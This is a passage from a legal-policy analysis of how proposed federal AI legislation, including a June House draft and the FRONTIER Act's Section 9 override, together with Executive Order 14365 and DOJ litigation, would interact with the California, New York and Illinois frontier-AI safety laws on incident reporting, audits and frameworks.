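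Voluntary guidance carries much less of this risk. It imposes no federal duty and usually has no federal penalties, so there is little for a state penalty to disrupt.

If a court struck down a state's penalty for breaching a federal standard, the state could still penalise a developer that had also missed the state's own deadline.

### Five possible outcomes for a developer

Suppose a federal standard calls for developers to report all four kinds of critical safety incident to a federal agency within ten days. It matches the states' reporting rules except for the deadline, but it does not require audits. Only California could designate it. The table shows what a developer would have to do under each form the federal standard could take.

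| Outcome | Report in California | Report in New York and Illinois | Effect of the clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal standard | To the state within 15 days | To each state within 72 hours | None yet |
| Voluntary guidance | To the state within 15 days, or to the federal agency within 10 days after a declaration | To each state within 72 hours | A choice of route in California |
| Federal minimum that preserves stricter state law | To the federal agency within 10 days, and to the state within 15 unless the developer has declared | To the federal agency within 10 days, and to each state within 72 hours | One report fewer in California |
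| Federal statute silent on state law | Same as under a federal minimum, unless a court finds the state duty displaced | Same, with the same exception | One report fewer in California, and an argument for the state in court |
| Express override of state reporting rules | Only to the federal agency, within 10 days | Only to the federal agency, within 10 days | None |

Developers are in the first of these positions now, because no current federal standard seems to qualify. Only federal law can displace state law, so voluntary guidance would leave every state duty in place. Developers would also have the most choice under this outcome, because they could ignore the federal standard and report to the state.

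Congress could set a federal minimum and include a savings provision, which preserves certain state laws. House plans reported in November 2026 would take this approach and keep stronger state laws in force. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline whatever deadline Congress chose. The clauses would remove duplicate reports where the federal rule was strict enough, and the stricter state rule would apply elsewhere.

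A federal statute that does not mention state law would be the hardest to plan for. Until a court ruled, a developer that stopped reporting to New York would risk a penalty there, so it would be safer to send both the federal and state reports. Morrison Foerster's argument matters most in this situation, but if the state won in court, the developer would still have the duties it had challenged.

An express override would be the simplest for developers if Congress drafted it clearly. Neither of the published House texts is entirely clear.

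### The June draft: a three-year override

Section 121 of the June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft preserved generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and state laws on activities "occurring upon or after" a model's deployment.

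Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal rules. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish federalization from preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, likewise expected the override to affect those three laws most in its analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but warned that many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

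The draft might displace some state incident-reporting duties and preserve others. If a model injures someone during training, the state's reporting duty concerns development, so the draft would probably displace it. If the same model injures a customer after release, the state could argue that the exception for deployed models preserves the duty. The developer would then have to work out whether an incident concerned development or deployment before it knew whom to report it to.

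Models that a company uses only internally would be harder still to classify. The draft's general definition of "deploy" requires the developer to make a model available to a third party, but Section 121's own definition requires only that the developer make it "available for use". A state could argue that giving a model to the company's own engineers counts as deployment, and that the state's rules on internal use therefore survive.

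The end of the three years could also have caused trouble in Illinois. An override does not repeal a state law, so Illinois could probably have enforced its audit duty again once the ban lapsed. But the draft's section on independent audits would have expired at the same time, ending the federal audit that might have replaced the state's.

### The FRONTIER Act: fewer subjects, no time limit

The sponsors rewrote the override before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. They narrowed it in response to feedback, according to a release on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected in June, endorsed the new bill.

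Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that merely use AI, laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI, and rules on what state governments buy.

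The override covers less AI law overall than the June version, but it is harsher on the three frontier laws because it applies to incidents both before and after a model's release, and because Section 9 has no expiry date. The table compares the two versions' likely effects, assuming the FRONTIER Act's override reaches existing state laws.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
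| Incident reports | Displaced for models in development; probably remain for released models | Displaced |
| Transparency reports | Probably remain, because developers owe them at release | Displaced |
| Publishing a frontier AI framework | Displaced at least for work before release | Displaced |
| Following the framework | Displaced at least for work before release | Unclear |
| Illinois's independent audit | Displaced at least for work before release | Displaced |
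| Whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably remain |

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would displace the duty to follow a framework, because the bill's first subject is the "disclosure" of safety practices. A developer that broke its own safety rules could argue that the duties to publish a framework and to follow it are inseparable, so the bill displaces both. California could reply that the bill displaces only the duty to publish. Even if the state lost, it might sue under its general law against deceptive business practices, which the bill preserves.

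Whistleblower protections would probably survive an override because they restrict how a company treats its employees, which does not fit any of the three subjects. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own, so the state rules could become more important after an override.

#### Does "new" include the existing state laws?

The word "new" in Section 9 could undo much of the override. California could argue that the duties in its law have existed since January 2026, so they would not be new if Congress passed the bill in 2027. On that reading, the three state laws would survive and the bill would only stop states from adding to them.

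The sponsors clearly want a different result. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the override targets closely related state laws and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. The bill also bars states from enforcing such obligations, not just adopting them, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if the bill covers laws already in force. A court would probably accept the sponsors' reading, but the summary is not part of the statute, and Congress could remove the doubt by deleting one word.

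Third, a "new" obligation could mean one that goes beyond federal law. The interoperability clauses might then survive in a limited form. If California had designated the FRONTIER Act and a developer had filed a declaration, the state would require nothing beyond federal law. California could then argue that a penalty for a late federal report created no new obligation, much as Florida could award damages in *Lohr* for breaches of duties that matched federal ones. New York would have a harder case, because its requirement to send it copies of federal reports is an extra duty and the bill's definition of incident reporting expressly includes reports to a state.

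A cautious developer could prepare for all three readings by continuing to send its state reports until a court ruled. The reports are short, and wrongly stopping them could cost up to $1 million. In Illinois, where the audit is expensive, a declaration would be useful if the state had designated the Act, because deemed compliance would protect the developer even if the override did not apply.

#### Gaps that the override could leave

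The override could leave some developers with neither state nor federal duties. For example, Illinois could require an audit that the FRONTIER Act does not if a company has high revenue but modest AI spending. Section 9 protects every developer of an AI model, including developers the bill does not regulate, so Illinois could no longer require that audit.

The same problem would arise if the Commerce Department raised the bill's computing threshold. A state could not respond by enforcing its own lower threshold, and withdrawing a designation would not help because federal law would still override the state's.

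There may also be a gap in reporting at the start, because Section 9 does not delay the override. If the override took effect when the bill became law, a developer might not have to report a loss of control to anyone until the Commerce Department's reporting system was ready.

### The Senate negotiations

The Senate bill under negotiation in September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Without a published text, it is impossible to tell whether the senators planned to override state rules on incident reporting too, or only those on when developers may release a model. A broad override would make the clauses unnecessary, while a narrow one might leave the states' reporting duties intact.

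### The executive order and the lawsuits

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a process for challenging state AI laws. The order also directed a White House office to recommend federal legislation preempting state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

On January 9, 2026, the Attorney General set up the task force that brings the challenges. Her memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's argument that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is especially hard on start-ups. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

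The president's executive order does not displace any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself overrode state law. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Garcia* that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers. The president's opposition to state AI laws therefore does not excuse a developer from complying with SB 53.

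A federal agency can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The FCC may lack that power for the disclosure standard that the order asked it to consider, because Congress wrote the main communications statutes long before frontier AI existed.

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Its first target was Colorado's SB24-205, which requires AI developers and the businesses that use their systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued to block the law on April 9, and the department moved to join the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado's law was also the only state law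 the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Colorado case offers little guidance on the frontier laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the Justice Department's complaint accuses Colorado's law of compelling discrimination and so violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be difficult to make against a duty to report that a model has injured someone. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says that the complaint does not discuss the law's effects on other states.

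The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11 and refer some to the task force. It had not done so when Jenner & Block wrote after the April filing. If the department later names one of the frontier laws, that law would remain enforceable unless a court blocked it or Congress overrode it.

Private lawsuits may pose a separate threat. xAI also sued to block AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block reported that the district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its Colorado case, xAI argues, among other things, that the state is compelling it to speak. A similar claim against the duty to publish a safety framework would not depend on preemption, and an interoperability clause would not resolve it.

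### One national rule or continued state authority

Supporters of a national rule argue that AI models are sold across state lines and that each additional state law raises the cost of compliance. Trahan's July announcement, republished by Capitol Releases, presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The findings in the June draft go further and treat model development as a matter of international competitiveness that requires uniform federal oversight.

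The warning about start-ups is a fairly weak argument against these three laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers and their texts are so similar. It is stronger when applied to audits, because a company could reasonably object to paying for separate audits in several states if others copied Illinois's requirement. Only Illinois has a clause that could let the company avoid duplicate audits.

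Opponents of an override worry about what happens when federal law is weak or out of date. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". He argued that states had acted as a backstop over the past two decades while Congress stalled. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledges progress in the July bill but objects to its override and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

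Such objections stopped an earlier override in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft was much narrower, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour still opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in criticising the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act would meet that test for the largest AI companies once its reporting system was running, because its list of incidents is broader than the states' and it adds outside assessments of whether safeguards are adequate, but it would not meet the test for companies that lost their state duties without gaining federal ones. Congress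 could fix most of this by limiting the override to developers that owe the matching federal duty, and by delaying it until the Commerce Department is ready to receive their reports.
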